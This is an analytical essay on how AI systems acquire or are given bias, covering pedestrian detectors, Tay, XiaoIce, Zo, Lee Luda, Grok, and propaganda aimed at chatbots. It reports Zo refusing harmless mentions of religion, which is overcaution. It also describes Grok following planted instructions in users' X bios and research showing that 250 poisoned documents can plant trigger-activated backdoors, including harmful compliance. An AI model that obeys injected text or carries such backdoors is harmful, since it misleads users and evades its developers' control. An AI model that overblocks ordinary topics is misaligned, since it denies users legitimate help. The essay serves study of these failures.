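The widespread claim that these systems are worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin goes back to a 2019 study by Benjamin Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern. They tested only two general-purpose detectors on one collection of images, but a post by Penn Engineering states the claim as a general fact.

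Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran a broader test, with eight detectors and 8,311 street images from four collections. They compared the share of each group that the detectors missed:

| Comparison | Difference in the share missed |
|---|---|
| Children and adults | 20.14 points |
| Women and men | 1.19 points |
| Darker and lighter skin | 0.44 points |

If a detector missed 30 of every 100 adults, a gap of 20 percentage points would mean it missed about 50 of every 100 children. Much of the gap may be because children are shorter and take up less of the picture. The gap is still a bias in the sense used here, because nothing about a car's purpose justifies protecting children less.

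The tiny skin-colour gap is good evidence against the claim that all detectors do worse on darker skin, but it doesn't rule out a gap in particular detectors or conditions. Li and colleagues could compare results by skin colour in only one of the four image collections, the American one, because the European ones had too few dark-skinned people. A manufacturer that tested its cars only on those European images could not have found such a gap even if it was large.

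The overall difference between women and men was small, but at night the detectors missed noticeably more women than men. Detection was more accurate and fairer in brighter scenes, so better lighting or cameras might help everyone.

The study covered only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so it leaves out cases such as a child half hidden by a parked car. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analyses fairness according to a pedestrian's pose and how much of the body is hidden.

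A car that misses a pedestrian in one image may still avoid a collision, because it takes many images each second and may have other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The eight detectors were research models, and commercial cars may use better ones. To find out whether children are at greater risk, investigators would need to test whether complete cars brake in time for a child as reliably as for an adult.

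## Microsoft's Tay: bias supplied by users

The hiring tools and robots described so far picked up their biases without anyone trying to corrupt them, but users did try to corrupt Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages within hours, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Much of the evidence suggests that this happened because Tay would repeat almost anything a user told it to repeat, which is a simpler explanation than the usual one, that internet users taught it to be a bigot.

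### From launch to shutdown

Microsoft designed Tay to chat like its intended audience, Americans aged 18 to 24. People could also talk to it on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The company called it an experiment in "conversational understanding" and promised it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Microsoft built Tay from public data, which it said it had cleaned and filtered, and from lines by a writing staff that included improvisational comedians.

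The most detailed timeline of the attack comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. Thomas searched /pol/, the politics section of the anonymous message board 4chan. He gives no time zone, so the 4chan times below may be in a different one from the others.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 March, morning | Tay posts its first message, a greeting to the world |
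| 23 March, 11:00 | The first thread about Tay appears on /pol/ |
| 23 March, 16:50 | A Twitter user stumbles on the command "repeat after me" |
| 23 March, 16:55 | Someone posts instructions for using it on /pol/ |
| 24 March, just after midnight | Tay signs off, saying that it needs sleep |
| 24 March | Microsoft deletes many of the worst posts |
| 25 March | Microsoft apologises |
| 30 March | Tay briefly returns |

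Tay was online for 16 hours, according to Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*. The Verge found more than 96,000 posts on the account the next morning. Neff and Nagy give about 93,000 at the end of April, probably because Microsoft had deleted posts in the meantime. The earlier figure is therefore the better one, and works out at about 100 posts a minute:

96,000 / 16 = 6,000 posts an hour

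Nobody seems to have published a count of Tay's offensive tweets. The press reprinted the worst ones, so offensive tweets may have been a small share of the total.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later Tay was posting again. It wrote about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft soon made the account private. According to Fortune (2016), the company said it had put Tay online by accident during testing.

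### Posts that Tay copied

If a user sent Tay the words "repeat after me", it agreed and then posted whatever the user sent next. Journalists documented this well at the time, and several news outlets traced many of the worst posts to it. In *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016), the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of posts and that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. Users would then take a screenshot of only the last step, so that Tay seemed to have made the remark unprompted. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so outsiders can't check his "almost always", but his account of how the command worked matches the others.

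An exchange in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* supports him. A user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues. The user then switched to "repeat after me" and got the remark. This is close to a counterfactual test, because the user and his aim stayed the same while the form of the request changed. BuzzFeed News concluded that Tay had absorbed hate speech and begun to produce it independently, but this exchange doesn't show that.

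Thomas at first believed something similar, writing that dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and that Tay could reuse them in later conversations. He then looked for examples, found none, and added a correction to Exploring Possibility Space the same day. A search of public posts can't rule out that Tay reused some phrases, but people have often repeated the claim without offering better evidence than he had.

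Copying a slur is a different failure from learning a prejudice. A bot that repeats everything has no bias of its own and would post a compliment or an insult alike. Tay's output became biased because the people who used the repeat command most eagerly wanted it to post abuse. The difference matters for repair because engineers can remove one command quickly, while a prejudice spread through thousands of learned phrases is much harder to find.

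It is less clear why the command existed. BuzzFeed News describes it as a playful game, which would make it a deliberate feature. Thomas thought developers had used it for testing and forgotten to remove it. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced it to ALICE, an open-source library of chatbot rules, after finding "repeat after me" in a copy of its code. That evidence is thin, because the public version of ALICE he tried answered the phrase with three dots, though "repeat this" worked. Many older chatbots had similar commands, so Microsoft's engineers could have borrowed the idea from any of them or written the command themselves.

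### Posts that Tay composed

Tay also wrote some offensive posts without being given the command. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it said the Holocaust was made up. In other posts, it called feminism a cancer and then said it loved feminism, and it praised Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, but also denied that she was a woman.

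These contradictions suggest that Tay was recombining phrases and had no settled view. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond made this point in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016). He described Tay as recording strings of words from users, cutting them up and reassembling them, and thought "learning" was the wrong word for that. The Gervais reply fits his description because it links atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler, which often appear together in online arguments, in a sentence that makes no sense.

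Recombining phrases can still produce a systematic bias if hostile users supply enough of them. According to Neff and Nagy, Tay stored past conversations, searched them for a match and ranked the possible answers. Microsoft never published the ranking method, but a simplified version shows the danger. Suppose a bot has 12 stored answers to a question about some minority, each from a different person. Nine are friendly, three are hostile, and the bot uses whichever kind is more common. Three trolls now send five hostile answers each:

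hostile answers = 3 + (3 × 5) = 18

friendly answers = 9

The bot's answer turns hostile. If it counted each person only once, six answers would be hostile and the friendly ones would still outnumber them. Hammond lists a limit on learning from any single user among the obvious fixes for Tay. Such a limit would not stop a larger group, because ten trolls with one answer each would bring the hostile total to 13. Trolls can most easily change the bot's answers on topics that few ordinary people discuss.

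The best public example of Tay picking up a prejudice this way comes from Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site. A user told Tay that Jewish people were probably behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon posted the claim as fact. The account doesn't establish that the user's message caused Tay's post, because Tay might have learned the conspiracy theory from its original data, or another user might have dictated it.

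Microsoft could use its records to determine whether Tay's hostility came from users or from the data it started with. It could take questions that users asked both early and late in the day, leave out replies that users dictated, and check whether the answers became more hostile. If Tay gave the same bad answers early and late, the fault lay in the starting data.

Microsoft's later publications do support the learning explanation. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalogue of attacks that the company had compiled with the research organisation MITRE and others. According to the "Tay Poisoning" entry on the catalogue's *Case Studies Page*, Twitter users coordinated to poison the bot's training data, which led it to produce more offensive material. This account deserves some weight because Microsoft, unlike Thomas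 and Ottenheimer, could examine the system, though it would deserve more if the company had released examples.

### Replies that staff wrote

According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay also had prepared answers for some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police put in a chokehold in 2014. These safeguards covered only subjects the staff had anticipated.

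Staff may have added more scripted replies during the day. Users had been pressing Tay to support Gamergate, an online campaign notorious for harassing women in the video-game industry, and one of its replies seemed to agree. Later it began sending nearly identical answers that condemned Gamergate and said all genders were equal. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that Microsoft's team had stepped in. The repeated wording is good evidence that a person wrote the reply, but weaker evidence that it was added that day, because a rule in place from the start might have missed the earlier message if it didn't contain the right keyword.

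Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and users sent it pictures of Hitler. The caption template didn't need to contain any prejudice to cause offence, because a cheerful remark became offensive when Tay added it to one of these pictures.

| Kind of post | Evidence that it happened | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated with "repeat after me" | Strong: many threads contain the command | What share of the offensive posts it explains |
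| Composed by the software | Strong: several posts answered ordinary questions | Whether the offensive ideas came from users or the original data |
| Written in advance by staff | Good: near-identical replies and reports of prepared answers | Whether staff added some of them during the day |

### The dispute over blame

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. The company first said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and reflected how people were talking to it. On the same day, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. In his later apology, Lee described "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee it, but did not say what the vulnerability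 was.

The 4chan threads partly support calling the attack "coordinated". Someone posted instructions and others followed them, but Thomas found that for almost six hours before that, users had been trying things more or less at random. They coordinated more by sharing a trick once they had found it than by planning the attack in advance.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that the abuse was not hard to foresee. Developers can never be sure how software will behave if it changes itself in response to the public, they argue, so developers should expect trouble and take precautions that ordinary software doesn't need. In their view, not knowing what a program will do doesn't excuse releasing it. They had made similar arguments in 2008 and 2011, so this isn't only hindsight, although the earlier warnings were general and did not predict the particular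 trick used on Tay.

Microsoft had built filters for Tay, run studies with varied groups of users and tested it under different conditions. But the tests evidently missed a command that strangers found on the first day. Twitter's problem with harassment was already well known. Tay insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer and frequent target of Gamergate, who argued that engineers should always ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

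If most of the damage came from users dictating posts to Tay, the case against Microsoft is stronger and Miller and colleagues' argument about learning software is weaker. A bot that couldn't learn would have posted the same slurs if it had the same "repeat after me" command. Ordinary testing could have caught the fault, because a tester only had to type the command followed by something vile.

Miller and colleagues also argue that people should have monitored Tay closely in its first 24 hours, and that this would have kept all of its offensive posts from the public. The cost would have been manageable. At 100 posts a minute and five seconds per post, the average load would have needed about nine reviewers at a time:

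100 / (60 / 5) = 8.3

Busy periods would have needed more reviewers. They would also have missed some posts, because a reply such as "i think i do" looks harmless without the question it answers. Still, paying nine or even thirty people for one day would have been a small expense for Microsoft, and the company could have admitted fewer users at first.

Neff and Nagy argue that Tay's posts came from users and software acting together, an arrangement they call "symbiotic agency". They examined 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two main reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim of human nastiness, while others saw it as a sign of technology running out of control. Neff and Nagy think neither explanation works, because each blames only the users or only the software.

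This is a good description of how the posts came about, since they required both trolls to supply the abuse and a bot that would obey them. But it doesn't settle who should have prevented the posts. Neff and Nagy didn't set out to explain Tay's inner workings, and the tweets they collected are evidence of what people thought about the bot, not of what caused its behaviour. The trolls deserve blame for choosing to be abusive, but only Microsoft could have removed the command, held back posts for review or launched the bot somewhere else.

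In *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), the AI researcher Joanna Bryson wrote that Microsoft should have known better because other developers already worked to a higher standard, but she gave the company credit for taking responsibility for the mistake. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said, "As designers of AI, it's our responsibility", as quoted in ITPro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*.

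### XiaoIce's better record in China

Microsoft had reason to expect a calmer launch, because Tay was based on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014. By 2016 XiaoIce had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations. Neff and Nagy treat the two bots as largely the same code, which became "a racist sociopath" with American users but worked well on Chinese networks. They conclude that a bot's setting matters as much as its software.

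The comparison shows that this kind of chatbot can avoid failing as Tay did, but it can't establish that American users caused Tay's failure, because too much else differed. XiaoIce had different training conversations, another language and almost two more years of adjustment. Chinese platforms also operate under state censorship, which affects both what users write and what a company is willing to let a bot say. And nobody has established that XiaoIce would obey a command like "repeat after me".

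Tay's mistakes were also easier to see, because it posted publicly on Twitter while XiaoIce talked to people on less public networks. If one in a million of XiaoIce's conversations had gone badly, there would have been 10,000 bad ones, and journalists might never have heard of them. A clean public record is therefore weaker evidence that a bot behaved well if most of its conversations were private.

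XiaoIce did eventually cause offence, but of a different kind from Tay's. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed the chatbot from its QQ messaging service after reports that it had given unpatriotic answers, including that its "China dream" was to go to America, which would hardly have caused offence on an American platform.

### Zo and the cost of avoiding a subject

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016 and programmed it to avoid politics and religion, but it did not always do so. Mind Matters (2018) describes how BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent" and to give its opinion on the death of Osama bin Laden.

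Zo also avoided harmless mentions of religion and the Middle East. When the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin tested it for Quartz in 2018, it responded sympathetically to a message about being bullied, but refused to discuss religion when she said she was bullied for being Muslim. It also changed the subject when she mentioned a bar mitzvah or praised the falafel in the Middle East.

The pair of messages about bullying is another counterfactual test, and Zo failed it. The filter used words such as "Muslim" as a proxy for a hostile conversation. Trolls use those words, but so do Muslims talking about their lives. Users whose religion never triggered the filter got a friendlier chatbot. Microsoft introduced this bias through the filter's design while trying to prevent another Tay. The filter resembles the blocklists that Dodge and colleagues studied, which removed writing by minorities along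 with the abuse they were meant to catch.

A filter that processed whole sentences could have distinguished a complaint about bullying from an insult, but that was much harder for software in 2016 than it is for today's language models. Microsoft could at least have tested the filter on harmless messages as well as offensive ones. A team that measures only how many bad replies it has blocked will keep adding words to the filter's list.

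### Lee Luda: prejudice from private messages

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. It told some of them that it found lesbians disgusting, and it made hostile remarks about disabled people and other minorities. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

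News reports often compared Luda with Tay, and some users did try to abuse Luda, mostly by trying to draw it into sexual conversations. But its prejudice came from private chats that people had submitted to another Scatter Lab app, Science of Love, for an analysis of their relationships. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that the company had used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from about 600,000 people, to develop Luda. The bot took its replies from about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties.

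When Luda said something hateful, it was probably repeating what someone had written to a partner or friend. Those people weren't tampering with anything, and most didn't know a chatbot would reuse their words. The bias came from the data, as it did when hiring models learned from old résumés.

Bias from training conversations should be present from the first day, and a polite stranger can encounter it. Bias that a bot learns from its users should appear only after hostile people have talked to it, and should grow as they continue. In practice the two are harder to tell apart because users can ask leading questions. Someone who asks a bot why it hates a group may get a hateful answer drawn from training data that the bot would not otherwise have used. In that case the user has exposed a bias in the data without changing what the bot will tell the next person.

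Blocking abusive accounts might have helped Tay, but it would not have changed Luda's bank of replies. Scatter Lab also had a privacy problem that Microsoft did not, and in April 2021 the regulator fined it about 103 million won ($92,000) for misusing personal data. When the company relaunched Luda in 2022, it replaced the real people's messages with software-generated sentences.

### Why most chatbots no longer learn live

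Developers of today's large chatbots generally train and test a model, then stop changing its weights before they release it. The software includes the earlier parts of a conversation in the model's input, so the model can use what someone wrote before, but its weights stay the same. A user who gets a racist reply from a chatbot therefore has not changed the answers other people get.

Fixed weights also make testing more useful, because test results may soon stop applying to a model whose weights change with every conversation. But a fixed model becomes out of date, so developers train new versions at intervals, often partly on recent conversations or public web text. Users can still influence the model this way, though more slowly. The developer has time to check the material, but data poisoning remains possible.

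Many chatbots now also have a memory, which stores notes about a user and adds them to later conversations. If someone keeps expressing a prejudice, these notes can make the chatbot's replies more likely to reflect it. This normally affects only that person's conversations, and they may just find the chatbot agreeable. But when several people share a memory, as colleagues might with a workplace assistant, notes about one person can affect the answers the others get, which is closer to what happened with Tay.

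User ratings can affect more people, because a company can use them to train a model that everyone shares. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Nobody had attacked the system, but many people like agreement and rated agreeable answers highly. An organised group could use ratings to bias a model deliberately by rating answers on a subject that few others rate, much as the three trolls outvoted nine ordinary people in the example above.

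None of this prevents a chatbot from copying what users say, which requires no learning. A chatbot that replies in public, as Grok does on the social network X, can still post something vile because a user asked it to, so its developer needs to test for that before launch.

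## Tampering by developers and through planted text: Grok and poisoned training data

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies on X to anyone who tags it. In May 2025 it began telling people about a supposed genocide of white South Africans, regardless of what they had asked, and in July it praised Hitler. xAI traced both episodes to Grok's instructions, which only the company could edit, whereas Tay's worst posts had come mostly from users.

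### How a system prompt steers every answer

When someone asks Grok a question, the software puts xAI's standing instructions in front of it, adds any posts or web pages it has looked up, and gives the model the whole text to continue:

reply = a likely continuation of (system prompt + retrieved text + user's question)

Editing a chatbot's prompt does not change the model's weights. Because the same instructions precede every conversation, one new sentence can bias a huge number of answers at once, and deleting it usually removes the bias. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update.

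A prompt has a less predictable effect than a rule in an ordinary program. The St George's program penalized every form with a foreign name. A language model's output depends on the rest of its input and its training as well as the instruction, so the instruction may only partly work or may affect answers on unrelated subjects, and both happened with Grok.

xAI had already had one embarrassment of this kind. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder said that an employee had added the line on their own initiative and that code review had missed it.

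### The "white genocide" posts of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them, then brought up attacks on white farmers in South Africa. xAI fixed the problem within hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had bypassed its code review.

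There is good evidence that the prompt was the cause. David Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested at the time that either xAI had deliberately set the bias or outsiders had poisoned Grok's data. Poisoned training data would be unlikely to make a chatbot raise one subject in every answer and then stop the same day. Grok also told a user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. Chatbots often invent explanations for their behaviour, so this would be weak evidence alone. But a chatbot can sometimes repeat its system prompt accurately, because the prompt is part of its input. xAI's statement also matched what Grok had written.

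It is harder to check whether the change was really unauthorised. Musk had accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", and in April Grok had contradicted him on this. Someone at xAI may have wanted Grok to agree with him, but that doesn't show that he asked for the change. xAI's edit records could show who made it, though perhaps not who, if anyone, ordered it.

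In either case, one person could change what Grok told everyone on X. The inquiry into St George's had warned against this in 1988, recommending that nobody have sole charge of any stage of selection. xAI promised to stop employees changing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. IT-Online quotes the company as saying the public would be able to review every change.

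A few days later, Grok's output cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust and attributed this to the same prompt change. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI did not clarify whether the prompt change and the Holocaust replies were connected. A chatbot's explanation of its own output can't establish whether they were, especially as the instruction had been about South Africa.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

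*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. xAI also added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and treated a Jewish surname as a sign of hatred towards white people. xAI stopped Grok's text replies that evening.

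Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, xAI apologized and blamed its own software. It said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. They also told it to match the tone and language of the post it was answering.

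This is a believable cause. A bot that copies the tone of a thread full of antisemites will tend to write antisemitic replies. Tay similarly posted whatever users dictated, but nobody has to give Grok a command. The timing also fits, since the 16 hours from 11 p.m. cover most of 8 July.

But xAI had added the "politically incorrect" line only days earlier, so the timing can't separate the two. xAI removed the line after the outburst and put it back on 15 July, and no comparable outburst seems to have followed. The line was therefore probably not enough by itself to cause the outburst. This isn't conclusive, because by then xAI had also rebuilt the software and said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted.

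The software developer Simon Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed in its apology did not appear in the history of the company's published prompts. This doesn't contradict xAI's account, since the old instructions could have been stored elsewhere in the code. But someone who had checked GitHub every day, as xAI had invited the public to do in May, would not have seen that sentence.

On the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok by rewording its instructions, and he blamed "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the trained system that those instructions steer (quoted in Maginative, 2025). But xAI said in its apology that the faulty update was separate from the language model. Both explanations may be partly right, because instructions can only draw out text that the model is able to produce. xAI could measure the two effects by running the posts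 of 8 July through the same model with and without the old instructions, and then giving those instructions to a different model.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, including that Grok could encourage discrimination (Sizov, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*). If his claims are true, the return of the old instructions may still have been an accident, but xAI had less excuse for being unprepared.

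### Old prompts, same questions

The New York Times ran a counterfactual test on Grok's politics, changing the developer's instructions while keeping the questions the same. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

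By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions (at least 21), particularly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers (about 14) had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The prompts affected Grok's answers, but they were an imprecise way to control a model's opinions.

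xAI says that it wants Grok to be politically neutral, so a deliberate tilt in either direction is a bias by the company's own standard. Its defenders could answer that Grok began too far to the left and that the new prompts corrected it. The researcher David Rozado did find left-leaning answers when he gave Grok a political quiz in 2023. Against this, the Times also tested a version for businesses that runs without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. That comparison is useful but not decisive, because ChatGPT and Gemini may have a political lean of their own.

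Factual questions avoid some of this difficulty. With its May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Between the two, Musk publicly complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be more deadly. Grok's two claims don't strictly contradict each other, since one side can be associated with more incidents and the other with more deaths. But a chatbot shouldn't switch from declining to answer to answering confidently because its owner has changed its instructions on tone.

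Grok could also favour its owner's views without being instructed to. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI said that when people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had also searched the web, found a meme about Grok's own July posts, and answered "MechaHitler".

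### Instructions hidden in users' profiles

In August 2026 Grok posted false accusations against Musk and called for an assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). An earlier IBTimes UK report traced the posts to text that users had put in their X bios.

In a prompt injection, a model follows text that it should have treated only as information. This can happen because the software combines the company's instructions, the retrieved posts and the user's question into one piece of text, and the model has to determine which parts to follow. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this evidently does not always work. Outsiders could therefore steer Grok without access to xAI's code, but only in conversations where the software retrieved their text.

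### What poisoned training data does differently

Someone who poisons training data acts before the model's release. Training spreads the effect of the planted text across the model's weights, so nobody can read it the way they could read a line in a prompt. xAI undid its May change to Grok's prompt within hours, but a developer who discovers poisoned data after release may have to retrain the model, or at least train it further on clean text.

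Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem either. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called a trigger, so tests that don't include the trigger won't detect it.

Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models seem safer, because they learn from far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

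Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

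The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same data would have had to plant about 155,000 documents. One person could write 250.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In those fine-tuning tests, the planted examples taught models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

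### From gibberish to prejudice

The 250 documents taught models to write gibberish. A similar number could perhaps teach a model to disparage a group of people, but that is an inference, because none of these experiments planted a prejudice.

The inference is fairly good for a hidden prejudice that appears only after a trigger, since the researchers planted three quite different behaviours this way. It is much weaker for a prejudice that affects every conversation. An unusual trigger may appear nowhere else in the training data, so every document containing it teaches the same lesson. Ordinary text about a group would compete with the hostile text. If a million documents mention the group, 250 hostile ones make up only:

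250 / 1,000,250 = 0.025%

For a little-known person whom only 20 other documents mention, the share would be 250 / 270, or 93%. These shares suggest that planted text is most dangerous to people and subjects that few others write about, though they are not forecasts of what a model will say. Tay's users had a similar advantage on topics that ordinary people seldom raised.

The study has other limits. Many current models have far more than 13 billion weights. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training given to commercial chatbots. But getting text into the training data may not be hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training collection.

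Other experiments have planted a bias directly. Isley and colleagues did this by altering the admissions scores throughout their data, whereas an outside attacker would usually control only a small part of the data.

Wan and colleagues needed far fewer changes in 2023. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan's team used 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make T5, an older language model, treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. If the phrase is someone's name, the model becomes biased against that person. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers often get from contractors and can check more easily than billions of web pages.

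A study published in Nature in May 2026 used real propaganda and no trigger. It examined the influence of state-controlled media on language models, particularly in China (Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). Models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, and such languages may differ in other ways. But the researchers also found text scripted by the Chinese state in training datasets, and when they gave an open model extra training on state-coordinated media, its answers became more positive.

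That last experiment is the best evidence here that slanted text can shift a model's everyday answers. It doesn't show how little text would be enough, and it concerns attitudes to a government, not to an ethnic group. State media write mainly for human readers, so much of this bias may have reached the models without anyone trying to tamper with them.

### Did Russian propaganda sites "groom" chatbots?

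Some propaganda may be meant for AI systems. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argues in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network is mainly aimed at search engines and the programs that collect training data, a tactic called "LLM grooming". NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

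Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots the following month and found far fewer repeats:

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
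| Linked to the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two teams found fairly similar rates of linking to Pravda. They differed mainly over how often chatbots repeated the falsehoods, probably partly because they asked different questions. NewsGuard wrote 150 of its prompts, a third of the total, as if they came from a "malign actor" trying to get misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards. The headline figure would have been the same if all 150 had succeeded and almost none of the others had.

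The real results were less lopsided. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", a question an ordinary user might ask after seeing a rumour. But NewsGuard didn't report results separately for each kind of prompt, so the 34% isn't a good estimate of what most users would encounter.

Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that the chatbots flagged as disinformation. This seems too harsh, because NewsGuard counted debunked claims separately. However, it did count a repeated claim as misinformation even if the chatbot added a note of caution, which would have raised its figure somewhat.

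Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which there is little reliable information. All 34 links to Pravda came in answers to narrow questions about claims that mainstream outlets had mostly ignored. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that chatbots used Pravda because they found no better sources, and that there is little evidence that grooming succeeded.

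Their results are good evidence that the network hadn't changed chatbots' answers on Russia in general. They are weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, because a propagandist would also succeed most where nobody else had written anything. Lawfare argues that some falsehoods reach chatbots as a side effect of spreading widely online, while others are direct attempts to corrupt the systems. The academic test had only 13 questions, so it can't show how common each is.

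According to Ridl, a second study, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also supports the data-void explanation. It found that chatbots gave links to pro-Kremlin sources much more often in answers about NATO and peace talks than in answers about Ukrainian refugees. The NATO result is an imperfect fit for that explanation, since reliable outlets don't neglect NATO.

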